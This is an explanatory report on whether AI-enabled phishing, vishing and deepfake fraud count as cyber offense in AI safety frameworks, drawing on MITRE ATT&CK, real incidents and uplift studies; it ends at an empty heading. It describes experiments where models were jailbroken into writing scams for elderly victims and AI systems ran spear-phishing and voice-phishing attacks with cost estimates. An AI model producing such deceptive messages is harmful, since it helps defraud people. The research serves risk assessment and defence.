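# Whether AI-enabled phishing, social engineering and fraud count as cyber offense

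## What are social engineering, phishing and fraud, and what is a hazard category?

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person into giving away access, information or money. Con artists did this long before computers existed, and much of it now happens by email, text message, phone and video call. Generative AI (software that produces text, images, speech and video on request) can write the messages, copy people's voices and fake their faces.

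AI developers and governments sort the dangers of advanced AI into hazard categories. One of these is cyber offense, the use of AI to attack computer systems. Developers and governments disagree about how to classify attacks that target people. Some schemes place AI-enabled phishing and fraud under cyber offense, others place them under a separate category such as manipulation or fraud, and the rest leave them out. The choice matters because a developer's safety tests and release rules tend to follow its categories.

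Official definitions of social engineering differ on whether it has to involve an attack on computers. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which gathers definitions from government documents, gives several under *social engineering*. One covers tricking someone into revealing information "that can be used to attack systems or networks", and another adds "committing fraud" to the list of aims. A con artist who talks an accountant into a bank transfer is a social engineer only under the second definition. The narrower definition also appears in a US federal rule on staff training, which ATO Pathways reproduces, while TechTarget's *What are social engineering attacks*, a reference article for IT staff, lists "financial gain" as an aim alongside access. The broad definition leaves open whether social engineering counts as cyber offense, whereas the narrow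 one settles the question in advance by excluding any deception that does no harm to a computer.

Phishing is sending deceptive messages to many people, as when thousands of bank customers receive a link to a copy of the bank's login page. Spear phishing tailors the message to one target. The North Korean espionage group Kimsuky does this to Western foreign policy experts, according to O'Neill and Heiding's *AI-Enhanced Social Engineering Will Reshape the Cyber Threat Landscape* (2025). Vishing is phishing by voice. For example, a caller might claim to be an employee who has lost his password and ask the IT help desk for a new one. Pretexting is inventing an identity or situation that makes a request seem normal. According to O'Neill and Heiding, North Korean hackers once hired an actor to hold a fake job interview in Spanish so that an employee of a cash-machine network would download malicious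 software.

In business email compromise (BEC), someone poses as an executive or a supplier to redirect a payment. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to the territory's legislature in June 2024, gives an example from the month before. A fraudster posing as a trading company's finance chief in the UK used WhatsApp and a video call, without any email, to get an employee to transfer nearly HK$4 million. Despite the name, the definition of BEC in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) now extends to phone numbers and virtual meeting applications.

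Vishing refers to a channel, pretexting to a kind of story and BEC to a goal, so a single telephone call can be all three.

### Deception for access and deception for payment

The attacker's aim matters more for classification than the channel. In deception for access, the attacker wants to get into a computer system, and the deceived person supplies a password, resets an account or opens a file. The damage comes afterwards, from what the attacker does inside. In deception for payment, the attack is complete when the victim hands over the money, and nobody has to break into a system.

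Social engineering to gain access and fraud to obtain money can use identical techniques. An attacker using a cloned voice could ask for a password reset or a bank transfer, and an AI model that can do one can presumably do the other. Some attacks also combine the two. A BEC fraudster may first phish his way into a real mailbox, read the correspondence about an unpaid invoice, and then send the customer new bank details. Account takeover also involves both, though the FBI classifies it as fraud. A criminal poses as a bank's support staff, obtains a customer's login and empties the account.

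### Intrusions, and two kinds of cybercrime

Security specialists usually describe harm to a computer system in terms of three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means that only authorised people can change the data or the system. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. An intruder who copies customer records violates confidentiality, and one who alters a supplier's bank details in a database violates integrity. Ransomware, malicious software that blocks access to a system until the owner pays, violates availability.

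Deception for access leads to harm of this kind, but deception for payment may leave all three properties intact. For example, an employee with the authority to make payments may make one because they are mistaken about who asked for it. The bank then carries out a valid order, and the ledger correctly records the payment.

Criminologists and police make a similar distinction in different words. Cyber-dependent crime can be committed only with computers, such as illegal access to data. Cyber-enabled crime is older crime, such as fraud, that computers make easier or larger in scale. The terms became widely used through a 2013 review of the evidence on cybercrime that Mike McGuire and Samantha Dowling wrote for the British Home Office. Other jurisdictions adopted the distinction, including Hong Kong, where the Law Reform Commission used it to divide its study of cybercrime. The Commission finished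 its consultation on cyber-dependent offences in 2022 and left cyber-enabled ones for the next stage. The Hong Kong Government gives "setting up a phishing website" as an example of cyber-enabled crime. This example shows a limit of the distinction, which classifies offences one at a time even though a phishing website may be the first step of an operation that ends in a cyber-dependent break-in.

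In US crime statistics, reported losses from fraud are far larger than those from crimes such as data breaches and ransomware. The public reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025. The FBI attributes $17.7 billion of this, or 85%, to what it calls cyber-enabled fraud, in which the largest categories were investment fraud ($8.6 billion) and BEC ($3.0 billion). It lists five crime types separately as cyber threats: data breaches, ransomware, malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and SIM swaps. Their reported losses add up to about $518 million, or 2.5% of the total.

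That ratio exaggerates the gap. The FBI's ransomware figure leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs, which can be most of the damage, and some victims report no loss figure. The FBI also sorts some crimes oddly. It counts SIM swapping, in which a criminal tricks a mobile phone company into moving a victim's number to another handset, as a cyber threat, even though it defines it as social engineering. Phishing and spoofing, the most common complaint with 191,561 reports, falls into neither group. It is not one of the five cyber threats, and the fraud total adds up to the dollar without it.

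### What a hazard category does

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tracks in its most capable models and what it does when one appears. A hazard category is a class of danger within that framework, with its own definitions, tests and duties. How a risk is classified therefore affects how the developer tests for it and what it must do about it.

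The developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack whom, by what steps and with what harm. It then builds tests for the abilities those steps require. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model needs extra protection, and commits to safeguards once the model reaches it, such as stricter filters on requests, limits on who may use the model, or a delayed release.

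*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the thresholds that developers had set for cyber risk. These typically concern software. For example, a model reaches Amazon's threshold if it would enable a moderately skilled attacker to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities (exploitable flaws) and automate their exploitation.

Suppose a new model can hold convincing phone conversations in a cloned voice thousands of times a day. A developer whose cyber threat model includes the deception of help-desk staff has a reason to measure this ability and a threshold to compare it with. A developer whose threat model covers only software flaws could run every cyber test in its framework and correctly find the model well below the threshold, without measuring this ability. The framework would then apply no test, threshold or safeguard to the ability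 unless another category, such as manipulation or fraud, covered it.

Developers still have other safeguards, such as training models to refuse harmful requests and banning users who break their rules. Jackson and colleagues note that xAI's 2025 framework relied on a "basic refusal policy" against cyber misuse and had thresholds only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The weakness of such a policy is that it sets no capability level at which a model must get stronger protection.

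Including a risk in a hazard category achieves little if the tests for it are poor. Jackson and colleagues found that many existing thresholds rest solely on capability benchmarks or narrow threat scenarios, with weak links to evidence about real attacks. Their worked example of a better method is AI-augmented phishing, which they treat as a cyber risk without much argument.

### Marks & Spencer, 2025

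A serious intrusion at the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) in April 2025 began with a deception. Its chairman, Archie Norman, described the attack to members of parliament that July, in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The attackers got in on 17 April through what he called "sophisticated impersonation". They posed as a particular person whose details they had, and the entry also involved a third party. M&S discovered them on 19 April. Norman said the company believed that the group that instigated the attack had worked with DragonForce, a ransomware operation thought to be based in Asia. He declined to say whether M&S had paid a ransom.

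M&S shut down some of its own systems to contain the attack. It stopped taking online clothing orders for seven weeks, according to Retail Gazette's *Marks & Spencer expects return to profit growth after cyber attack* (2026). ITPro's *M&S confirms customer personal data was stolen in recent attack* reported that the attackers also obtained customer data, but no usable card details or account passwords. The incident compromised both the availability of M&S's systems and the confidentiality of its data, so it is clearly a cyber attack in the ordinary sense.

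The cost depends on what one counts. Norman gave the committee an estimate of £300 million in lost profit before insurance and other recoveries. Marks & Spencer's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) lists £131.3 million of incident-related costs and £100 million of insurance proceeds. Adjusted profit before tax fell from £881.1 million to £671.4 million, though other factors also affect a year's profit.

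In July 2025, British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over the attacks on the retailers M&S, Co-op and Harrods. The journalist Krebs (2025) reported in *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group* that the breaches had been linked to Scattered Spider, a loose English-speaking group that often poses as employees or contractors to get past IT help desks. Norman did not, however, tell the committee whom the attackers had deceived at M&S.

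Nobody has established that the attackers used AI. Norman and his two colleagues answered 28 questions without mentioning it. The Guardian's *How ‘native English’ Scattered Spider group linked to M&S attack operate* (2025) reports that some of the group's members appear to be native English speakers, which could explain a good impersonation without AI. So although the case is good evidence of what deception for access can do, it doesn't show what AI adds to it.

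### Arup, 2024

Arup, a British engineering company, lost about $25 million in Hong Kong without any break-in. The Hong Kong Government gives the police account, which does not name the company. Someone posing as the chief financial officer of the UK head office sent an employee a phishing email and invited him to a video conference about confidential transactions. The people on the screen were deepfakes, synthetic video and audio that imitate real people. Police believe the fraudsters made them from public recordings of the officer they impersonated.

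The conference was a recording. The employee had no real exchange with anyone in it, and the fraudsters ended it on a pretext and sent their payment instructions by instant message. The fakes therefore only had to convince a viewer, which is much easier than convincing someone in a conversation. The employee authorised transfers to five local bank accounts, and discovered the fraud when he checked with head office. Fortune (2024), which identified Arup as the victim, put the loss at $25.6 million (HK$200 million) over 15 transactions.

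AI use is well supported here, since Arup itself confirmed the fake voices and images. The company also said the fraudsters had compromised none of its internal systems. In the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the episode "technology-enhanced social engineering" and said it "wasn't even a cyberattack in the purest sense". The episode still fits the definition of BEC, so it counts as cyber-enabled fraud.

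### The Hong Kong romance-investment ring, 2024

On 14 October 2024, Hong Kong police announced the arrest of 27 people suspected of defrauding individuals. The victims lost more than HK$360 million (about US$46 million), according to RTHK's *'Syndicate used deepfake to defraud through romance'* (2024), and lived in places including Hong Kong, mainland China, Taiwan and Singapore. The ring had operated for more than a year.

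CTV News' *Deepfake romance scam raked in US$46 million from men across Asia* describes a scam that typically began with a text message from an attractive woman who claimed to have added the wrong number. An online romance followed. Separate departments handled each stage, and a training manual taught the ring's members to learn the victim's worldview, build a persona to match it, invent past misfortunes to deepen his trust and then describe a future together. The last step was to get him to invest on a cryptocurrency platform that the ring had built with help from overseas.

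The Record's *Hong Kong police bust fraud ring that used face-swapping tech* reports that, according to police, the ring sent victims AI-generated photographs and used deepfake software to change the scammer's face and voice when a victim asked for a video call. The deepfake would have had to work live, unlike the Arup recording. These claims come from police statements at the time of the arrests, not from court findings. The HK$360 million is the total for the whole operation, and there is no separate figure for victims persuaded by a deepfake. Police also said that much of the work was done by recruits, who had a manual and a board that ranked them by their takings.

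## How does deceiving a person fit into models of a computer intrusion?

Security specialists divide an intrusion into steps so that defenders can look for each one, and deceiving somebody is often one of them. Phishing can therefore be classified as cyber offense on the grounds that it is a stage of an intrusion and intrusions are cyber offense. This argument depends on what the models of an intrusion contain.

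### The kill chain

The best-known model, the "kill chain", comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) took the term from US military targeting doctrine, where it covers the steps from finding a target to assessing the effect of a strike. It is called a chain because a failure at any one step stops the whole attack.

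Their version for computer intrusions has seven stages. An email that Lockheed Martin's security team caught on 3 March 2009 illustrates them:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker chooses targets and researches them. This one picked five people and copied a genuine form from the website of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics.
2. Weaponization: he packs malicious software into a file. Here a PDF contained the genuine form and a hidden installer.
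3. Delivery: he sends the file. The email invited nominations for the institute's committees and bore the name of someone who really worked there.
4. Exploitation: his code runs on the victim's computer. Opening the PDF would have triggered a flaw that Adobe had disclosed in February and did not fix until a week after the email.
5. Installation: the code sets up a backdoor, a program that gives the attacker lasting access.
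6. Command and control: the backdoor contacts the attacker's server, and he can now operate inside the network.
7. Actions on objectives: he does what he came for, usually copying data. The 2009 attacker never got this far.

A phishing message enters at delivery, the third stage. Deception also matters at exploitation, because the recipient has to open the file. Hutchins and colleagues note that an attacker at that stage can even "exploit the users themselves" instead of a software flaw. Users are also part of the defense, since the paper lists a "vigilant user" as the way to detect an attack at delivery.

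The same attacker came back twice that month, and his last attempt shows that skill at deception and skill with software need not go together. The email of 23 March had the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup" and no text, but its attachment exploited a PowerPoint flaw that Microsoft did not yet know about. The defenders recognised the attack partly because he had sent it through the same internet address as an earlier attack.

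Hutchins and colleagues define an intrusion as one in which the intruder uses a payload to breach a trusted boundary, establishes a presence inside the trusted environment, and acts from there. Emailed malware fits this definition well. A telephone call that persuades a help desk to reset a password fits less well, because the caller has no payload and may never install anything. The caller does still gain a presence inside from which to act, whereas in a pure payment fraud nobody gets inside.

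### Where ATT&CK places deception

MITRE, a non-profit US research organisation, maintains a more detailed model called ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers behave. It is arranged as a table. Each column is a tactic, which is what the attacker wants to achieve at a given moment, and the entries in it are techniques for achieving it. The main version, which covers company networks, has 15 tactics and 227 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the notes to the October release. The columns roughly follow the order of an intrusion, but an attacker may skip some and return to others.

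Deception appears in several columns:

| Technique | Tactic | What the deceiver wants |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing for Information | Reconnaissance | Passwords or other information useful for an attack |
| Phishing | Initial Access | Entry to the victim's systems |
| Social Engineering | Stealth | An action by an authorised person that leaves few technical traces |
| Internal Spearphishing | Lateral Movement | More accounts, starting from one he already controls |
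| Financial Theft | Impact | Money |

Two phishing emails with nearly the same wording can belong in different columns of MITRE's ATT&CK matrix. *Phishing* (2020) covers messages meant to gain access to victims' systems, typically by getting malicious code to run on them. *Phishing for Information* (2020) covers messages that only collect data, often login details. A link to a fake login page would usually go under Reconnaissance, the column for what an attacker does before gaining access, and an infected attachment under Initial Access.

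Attackers can also deceive people after they have broken in. MITRE's *Internal Spearphishing* (2019) describes attackers who take over one employee's account and use it to write to colleagues, who have good reason to trust the sender. The North Korean group Kimsuky has done this after stealing a victim's information. An AI model that writes convincing messages could therefore help an attacker at the beginning, middle and end of an operation.

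MITRE's *Financial Theft* (2023) is the ATT&CK entry most relevant to fraud. It includes business email compromise and "pig butchering", the kind of romance and investment scam that the Hong Kong ring ran, so ATT&CK does cover deceiving people into paying. MITRE classifies the impact as "availability" because victims lose the use of their money.

This stretches the meaning of "availability" a long way, because Arup's payment systems were available in the usual sense throughout the fraud. If losing money counts as losing availability, then so does having a wallet stolen, and the term no longer refers specifically to harm to computers. The entry is good evidence that security teams have to deal with fraud, but weak evidence that fraud is an attack on a computer system.

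MITRE isn't entirely consistent about the line either. Its Phishing technique in the version of ATT&CK for mobile phones includes voicemails, possibly in an AI-generated voice, that urge people to call back and send money. MITRE files the technique under Initial Access, although sending money doesn't give anyone access to a phone.

MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, D3FEND, links attack techniques to the digital objects they touch, but these links don't separate fraud from intrusion. The page on *Financial Theft* lists no such objects "(yet)", but the page on *Spearphishing Voice*, a technique whose whole purpose is to gain access to systems, lists none either. The blanks probably reflect an unfinished catalogue.

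### How MITRE redrew the line in 2026

In its October 2025 post on version 18 of ATT&CK, MITRE asked how much social engineering the catalogue should cover. Version 19 was released on 28 April 2026, and its biggest change for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), was to split the Defense Evasion tactic in two. Stealth now covers ways of going unnoticed, and Defense Impairment covers ways of damaging the defences, such as switching off security software.

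MITRE also added a technique called Social Engineering (T1684) under Stealth. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) describes it as a parent technique for manipulation through any channel, with Impersonation and Email Spoofing as sub-techniques. MITRE's text covers attackers who influence people into granting access, approving changes, disclosing information or running malicious software, "while minimizing technical indicators". It mentions AI-enabled voice calls and lists password resets alongside financial approvals, so the same entry covers deception for access and for payment.

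Stealth looks like an odd category for a technique that so often gets attackers in. MITRE probably chose it because an authorised person who carries out a request produces an ordinary-looking event, with no malware for a scanner to find. It may also have chosen it because Impersonation was already under Defense Evasion before the split. The first explanation fits MITRE's detection advice, which is to look for what happens just after a message or call, such as a password reset for an unusual requester, an approval outside working hours or a payment approval that departs from the normal pattern.

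Social engineering can still be a way into a system, despite its placement. Phishing remains under Initial Access, and according to the new entry, social engineering may include phishing. A fake call to a help desk can be stealthy and still provide initial access.

Version 19 also added techniques for preparing a deception. *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, gives their full text. One of them, Generate Content, has a written form that includes phishing lures, fraudulent financial messages, fake job advertisements and stories that sustain an invented persona. Its audio-visual form includes synthetic voice recordings and video that the attacker alters live during a conversation. The recorded conference in the Arup case and the face-swapping in the Hong Kong romance scam both fit the audio-visual form. Another new technique, Query Public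 AI Services, covers attackers who use a chatbot to research a company's staff or devise a plausible pretext.

MITRE's Generate Content technique is the same whether an attacker writes the deceptive material himself, pays someone else for it or uses an AI tool. In Positive Technologies' description of MITRE's approach, AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but does not change the underlying actions. MITRE excludes malicious code from the technique and covers it elsewhere in the catalogue.

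Version 20, of 13 October 2026, kept this arrangement, with Impersonation still under Stealth. According to MITRE, its main additions were AI-related techniques and recent campaigns, including attacks on US water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a Japanese security news article, lists prompt injection (planting instructions in text that an AI system will read), data theft through AI agents, and the theft of special passwords that let an attacker avoid a second login check. The number of techniques for company networks rose from 222 in April to 227, and the number of tactics stayed at 15.

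### A separate framework for fraud

Financial Theft is a single entry in ATT&CK, which gives little idea of how a fraud proceeds. Sundar wrote in *Fight Fraud with Threat-Informed Defense* (May 2025) that nobody had produced a detailed list of fraud techniques comparable to ATT&CK. MITRE published one in April 2026, the Fight Fraud Framework (F3), developed with banks such as Citigroup, JPMorganChase and Lloyds.

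F3 reuses ATT&CK's techniques where they apply and adds two tactics. Positioning covers what a fraudster does between getting in and taking the money, such as changing account settings. Monetization covers turning the proceeds into usable funds. Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron (2026), in *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3*, say that ATT&CK did not cover this behaviour because success in fraud depends on moving and extracting value, "not just gaining access".

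*MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) covers an incident only if it includes a cyber-based technique, such as phishing, malware or unauthorised access. It excludes fraud that is "solely physical, social, or paper-based". A phishing email is therefore enough to bring a fraud into the framework, even if no break-in follows. The framework requires a cyber-based technique because analysts need a digital trace to help them detect the next attempt.

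Readers can easily conclude too much from F3. MITRE's decision to build a second framework suggests that a model of intrusions is a poor model of fraud. But MITRE built it so that a bank's fraud and security departments could describe the same incident in the same terms, which is a reason to connect fraud with cybersecurity. The first version also concentrates on fraud as banks see it, and a bank sees little of a romance scam before the customer transfers money.

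### VERIS and the counting of intrusions

VERIS, Verizon's scheme for recording security incidents, has separate categories for "social" and "hacking" actions, and an analyst can record both for one incident. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1598 Phishing for Information Mappings*, which matches VERIS to ATT&CK, lists phishing and pretexting as varieties of social action. VERIS distinguishes them by whether the victim hands over data. Phishing always involves this, while pretexting is a dialogue built on an invented scenario.

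Suppose an employee types her password into a fake login page and the attacker uses it a week later to enter the company's network. An analyst using VERIS would record a social action and then a hacking action, without having to decide whether phishing is a kind of hacking. A developer writing a safety framework has less freedom to avoid that question, because it must decide which tests and thresholds apply to the deceptive step.

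The example also shows why published figures on how intrusions begin can differ. One analyst may record that the intruder got into the network with a stolen password, while another may record the same incident as phishing because someone was fooled along the way. Both are right, but only the second record adds to the share of intrusions counted as starting with deception. A third analyst may count phishing by email and list telephone calls separately.

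The reports also count different sets of incidents. Verizon's yearly report uses breach data that many organisations contribute, the security company Mandiant reports on investigations by its own staff, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers incidents affecting the EU. A company that hires outside investigators has probably suffered something serious, so its case may not resemble the average one. In some cases investigators don't find the point of entry, and leaving these out raises the share of every known cause. A percentage from one report can therefore be used to check a percentage from another only if both reports cover the same kind of incident and define deception the same way.

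Even a perfectly accurate figure for the share of intrusions that begin with deception would answer only part of the question. If most intrusions did, then deception for access would matter a great deal to computer security. But the figure would not cover frauds without an intrusion, because a sample of intrusions excludes them.

### Is phishing cyber offense because it is a stage of an intrusion?

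The argument from stages works best for the Marks & Spencer attack. The intruders knew about the person they impersonated, which suggests they had done reconnaissance. The impersonation then let them in, and the harm to data and systems followed. Understanding or preventing such an intrusion requires studying the deception as well as the software.

The Arup fraud begins in a similar way but then departs from the model. The fraudsters appear to have used public recordings of an executive, which resembles reconnaissance, and making the deepfakes resembles weaponization. The email and the video conference delivered the deception, and the employee believed it. But the fraudsters installed nothing and controlled no computer at Arup. Hutchins and colleagues hold that intruders can act on their objectives only after passing through the first six stages, whereas these fraudsters took the money straight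 after the fourth. By the Lockheed Martin definition, no intrusion took place, so the phishing email was not a stage of one.

ATT&CK can describe the Arup case using Generate Content, Impersonation and Financial Theft. The email that police called phishing does not meet MITRE's definition of Phishing, because its senders were not trying to enter a system. It doesn't fit Phishing for Information very well either, since they wanted a payment rather than a password.

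The Hong Kong romance ring is even further from an intrusion. The only system anyone needed to enter was the ring's own investment platform, and the criminals gave the victims access to it. ATT&CK names this type of scam under Financial Theft, but the attacker doesn't cross a trusted boundary.

A supporter of the argument could reply that fraud does have a later stage, because ATT&CK lists Financial Theft as an impact. The argument would then depend on what MITRE chooses to include. ATT&CK's Generate Content entry, for example, covers material for "influence activities" as well as for fraud. If being listed in ATT&CK were enough to make something cyber offense, political propaganda would count too. MITRE compiles ATT&CK to help defenders recognise what attackers do, not to sort dangers by the harm they cause.

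The reasoning also has a gap when an intrusion does follow, because a stage of an attack need not be as dangerous as the whole attack, or dangerous in the same way. Reconnaissance includes reading conference websites to find email addresses, and nobody would put a search engine in a hazard category for that. Phishing is more suspicious than reading a website because it involves deception, not because it is a stage in an attack.

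A better version of the argument looks at how much a stage contributes to the final harm. For an attack that depends on deception to get in, the chance of success is

P(success) = P(entry by deception) × P(reaching the goal, once inside).

In a hypothetical example, an attacker deceives his way into one company in ten and, once inside, reaches his goal one time in twenty, so he succeeds against one company in 200. If AI doubles his success at deception, he succeeds against one in 100. If he were skilled enough to reach his goal half the time once inside, the same improvement would take him from one company in 20 to one in ten. Better deception doubles his overall success in both cases, but it adds ten times as many successful attacks when he is more skilled.

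This gives a developer a reason to include deception used to gain access in its cyber threat model, even if the deceptive step harms no computer by itself. Testing persuasive emails or cloned voices isn't enough to measure the cyber risk, because the risk also depends on what the attacker could do after getting in and whether they have other ways in. A better phishing email helps an attacker less if they can easily buy stolen passwords or have a working exploit for the target company's software.

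*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives another reason not to judge an attack by how much of ATT&CK it covers. The paper maps real misuse of AI onto ATT&CK, in work for Anthropic that partly appeared in Verizon's 2026 report, and questions whether technical sophistication or the number of techniques shows how dangerous an attacker is. An attack consisting of one convincing phone call and a few routine commands would involve few ATT&CK techniques, but it could still shut down a retailer.

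## How much does AI help people who run phishing and fraud?

Uplift is how much more effectively, cheaply or often an attacker succeeds with AI than without it. If a tenth of people click on a link in an AI-written email, that figure means little without knowing how many would have clicked on an email by a competent human, and how long the human would have needed to write it.

### Four kinds of help

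AI can research targets, write convincing messages, hold long conversations, and run many attempts at once. A formula from Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, helps to show what each of these changes. Slightly simplified, the expected profit from one attempt is

profit = p × q × m − (w × t + C)

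Here p is the chance that the target clicks the link, q is the chance that a click leads to money, and m is the amount. The value of an hour of the attacker's time is w, t is the time he spends on each target, and C is his other costs, such as computing.

Researching a target raises p, because people are more likely to trust a message that mentions their actual work. When Heiding and colleagues researched four targets by hand, they needed an average of 23 minutes per person, and another 10 to write the email. An AI model that does the research therefore lowers t as well.

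Better writing makes an attack more likely to succeed mostly when the attacker is bad at the victim's language. For attackers who already write well, AI only saves time. As an example of attackers with weak language skills, O'Neill and Heiding cite North Korean hackers, who appear to have used Google Translate for the ransom notes in their WannaCry malware.

Conversation mainly affects q. A romance scammer may chat with a victim for weeks before the victim sends any money, and a caller who poses as the bank has to answer questions. Someone has to carry on these conversations, so they can also be the largest labour cost of a scam.

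Running many attempts at once increases volume and lowers the cost of each attempt, but it doesn't make any single attempt more likely to work. Once t is close to zero, a fraud with a tiny success rate can still be profitable, and the number of victims can rise even if p falls.

### Phishing emails

In a 2023 study, AI wrote less effective phishing emails than human experts did. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found that 30–44% of recipients clicked on emails written by OpenAI's GPT, compared with 69–79% for emails people designed using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a deceptive message credible. Generic phishing emails got 19–28%.

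The gap between AI and human experts had closed by the 2024 experiment. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but didn't know that the study was about phishing. In the group sent a generic phishing email, 12% clicked, compared with 54% in the group sent emails written by human experts. Emails that an AI system researched, wrote and sent by itself also got clicks from 54%, and 56% of the fourth group clicked when a person could correct the AI's work. The system found accurate and useful information on 88% of its targets. A journal published the study in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, but the results are from models that are now two years old.

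The tie between AI and the experts is weak evidence that they are equally effective. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between the true rates. It also compared AI emails tailored to each person with a single expert-written email that was sent to a whole group and only loosely fitted to an academic audience.

Heiding and colleagues assumed that a successful phish brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to money. Under those assumptions, a phisher who could otherwise earn an average Russian wage would make about $95 an hour more than that wage with the automated system, and $2 an hour less with the expert method. The two methods had almost identical click rates in this experiment, so nearly all of the difference comes from time, which the researchers put at 30 minutes per target for the expert and one minute for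 the AI.

The dollar figures are unreliable. Nobody has a credible estimate of how often a click on a phishing link leads to money, so the researchers used the rate at which visitors to legitimate commercial websites become customers. With their low estimate of 0.6% and a US wage, the automated system loses $11 an hour. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and say their profit estimates are probably too high as a result.

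A much larger experiment followed in 2026. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to about 7,700 addresses at a German university as part of its phishing awareness training. They compared four kinds of email:

| Kind of email | Sent | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
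| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 24.2% |

AI writing by itself made no difference in this study. The gain came from researching the targets, and a senior researcher who spent seven minutes on each target got better results than the AI. The AI took about 45 seconds and cost three cents per email, so it could produce fairly good spear phishing at a scale no human could match.

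However, only staff with some public information online could receive a personalised email, while the generic groups seem to have consisted mostly of staff without any, who clicked less. Among staff with public information, between 5.6% and 7.6% clicked on the generic AI email, depending on how much information there was, and between 6.3% and 12.7% clicked on the personalised emails. By this measure, AI personalisation less than doubled the click rate. This comparison is also rough, because the generic subgroups were probably small.

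Other features of the experiment also make AI look weaker than it is. Czybik and colleagues used small open models on their own hardware, because privacy rules ruled out commercial services, as did their assumption that the attacker would want secrecy. When they tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it produced better profiles. The university had also told its staff that a phishing exercise was coming. The 24.2% for human work gives an idea of how much room better models have to improve.

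Having more information about a target did not make the AI's personalised emails more effective. The staff with the most public information about them were the least likely to click on one, at 6.3%. Czybik and colleagues found that models given a lot of material paraphrased it and lost the specific details that make a message seem personal. These staff may also be more careful with email, since they clicked slightly less on the generic AI email too.

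*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also attributes the advantage of AI emails mainly to personal context, in this case from social media, rather than to fluent writing. It compares AI-written emails with real spear-phishing emails that people had reported to an anti-phishing organisation, and finds personalisation in 75–92% of the AI emails and 8.6% of the real ones. This is weaker evidence than a field experiment, because AI models rated the emails and the study didn't test whether people would click.

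Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California. They sent 268 emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked on at least one. They call these people "compromised", but they measured only clicks. They sent no human-written emails for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI made people more likely to click. They also tested whether six leading models would write scam messages aimed at older people, which bears on how easily criminals can get this help. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 complied least often. Each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with at least one way of asking.

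### Phone calls

One person can email thousands of targets but can call only one at a time, so automation could change voice phishing (vishing) more than email phishing.

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built a system that could phone people and converse with them. They had 240 paid participants play an employee of an invented company who had access to sensitive information. The system got that information from 52% of them, including 77% of those who had received no warning about such calls and 33% of those who had received the strongest warning. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

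This experiment resembles an attack on a help desk or an employee, which makes it one of the few to test whether voice calls can trick people into giving access. It is limited as evidence of uplift because the participants had nothing of their own to lose and no human callers tried the same task. It does show that by 2024 publicly available AI could sustain a deceptive phone call to the end for about a dollar.

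*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI voice models with human callers. In the study, 4,100 US adults judged scam calls from either recordings or transcripts. Across five scam stories, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply with the AI caller.

*AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* reports in its summary that the caller's story made a large difference to compliance. A cloned voice of a sister in trouble did best, at 36.1%. An appeal for a donation in a human voice reached 32.6%, while messages about account problems did poorly whichever company they named. How persuasive the caller seemed predicted compliance better than how human the caller sounded, whether or not the listener thought the caller was an AI.

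Listeners were also bad at telling AI voices from human ones. They identified AI voices as AI 70.3% of the time but human voices as human only 24.3–45.8% of the time, mostly because they tended to suspect any voice of being AI. Bhatti (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, likewise concluded that people can't reliably judge from the sound of a voice whether a scam caller is real.

These compliance rates come from answers to a hypothetical question, not from decisions during a live call, and they include people who answered "unsure." They are more useful for comparing voices than for predicting how many people would pay.

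Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main danger of AI vishing is currently "the economics of automation", not a new level of persuasiveness. Their own estimates, though, suggest that the profits are modest. A scammer loses $27 an hour using a human caller on a US wage and earns between $1 and $3 an hour using the best AI voices. At that rate, the AI system would have to run without a break for at least 226 days to recover the cost of building it. Few phone scammers pay US wages, so human callers usually cost less than these estimates assume. But a criminal who buys a finished tool doesn't have to pay the development cost.

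### Romance scams

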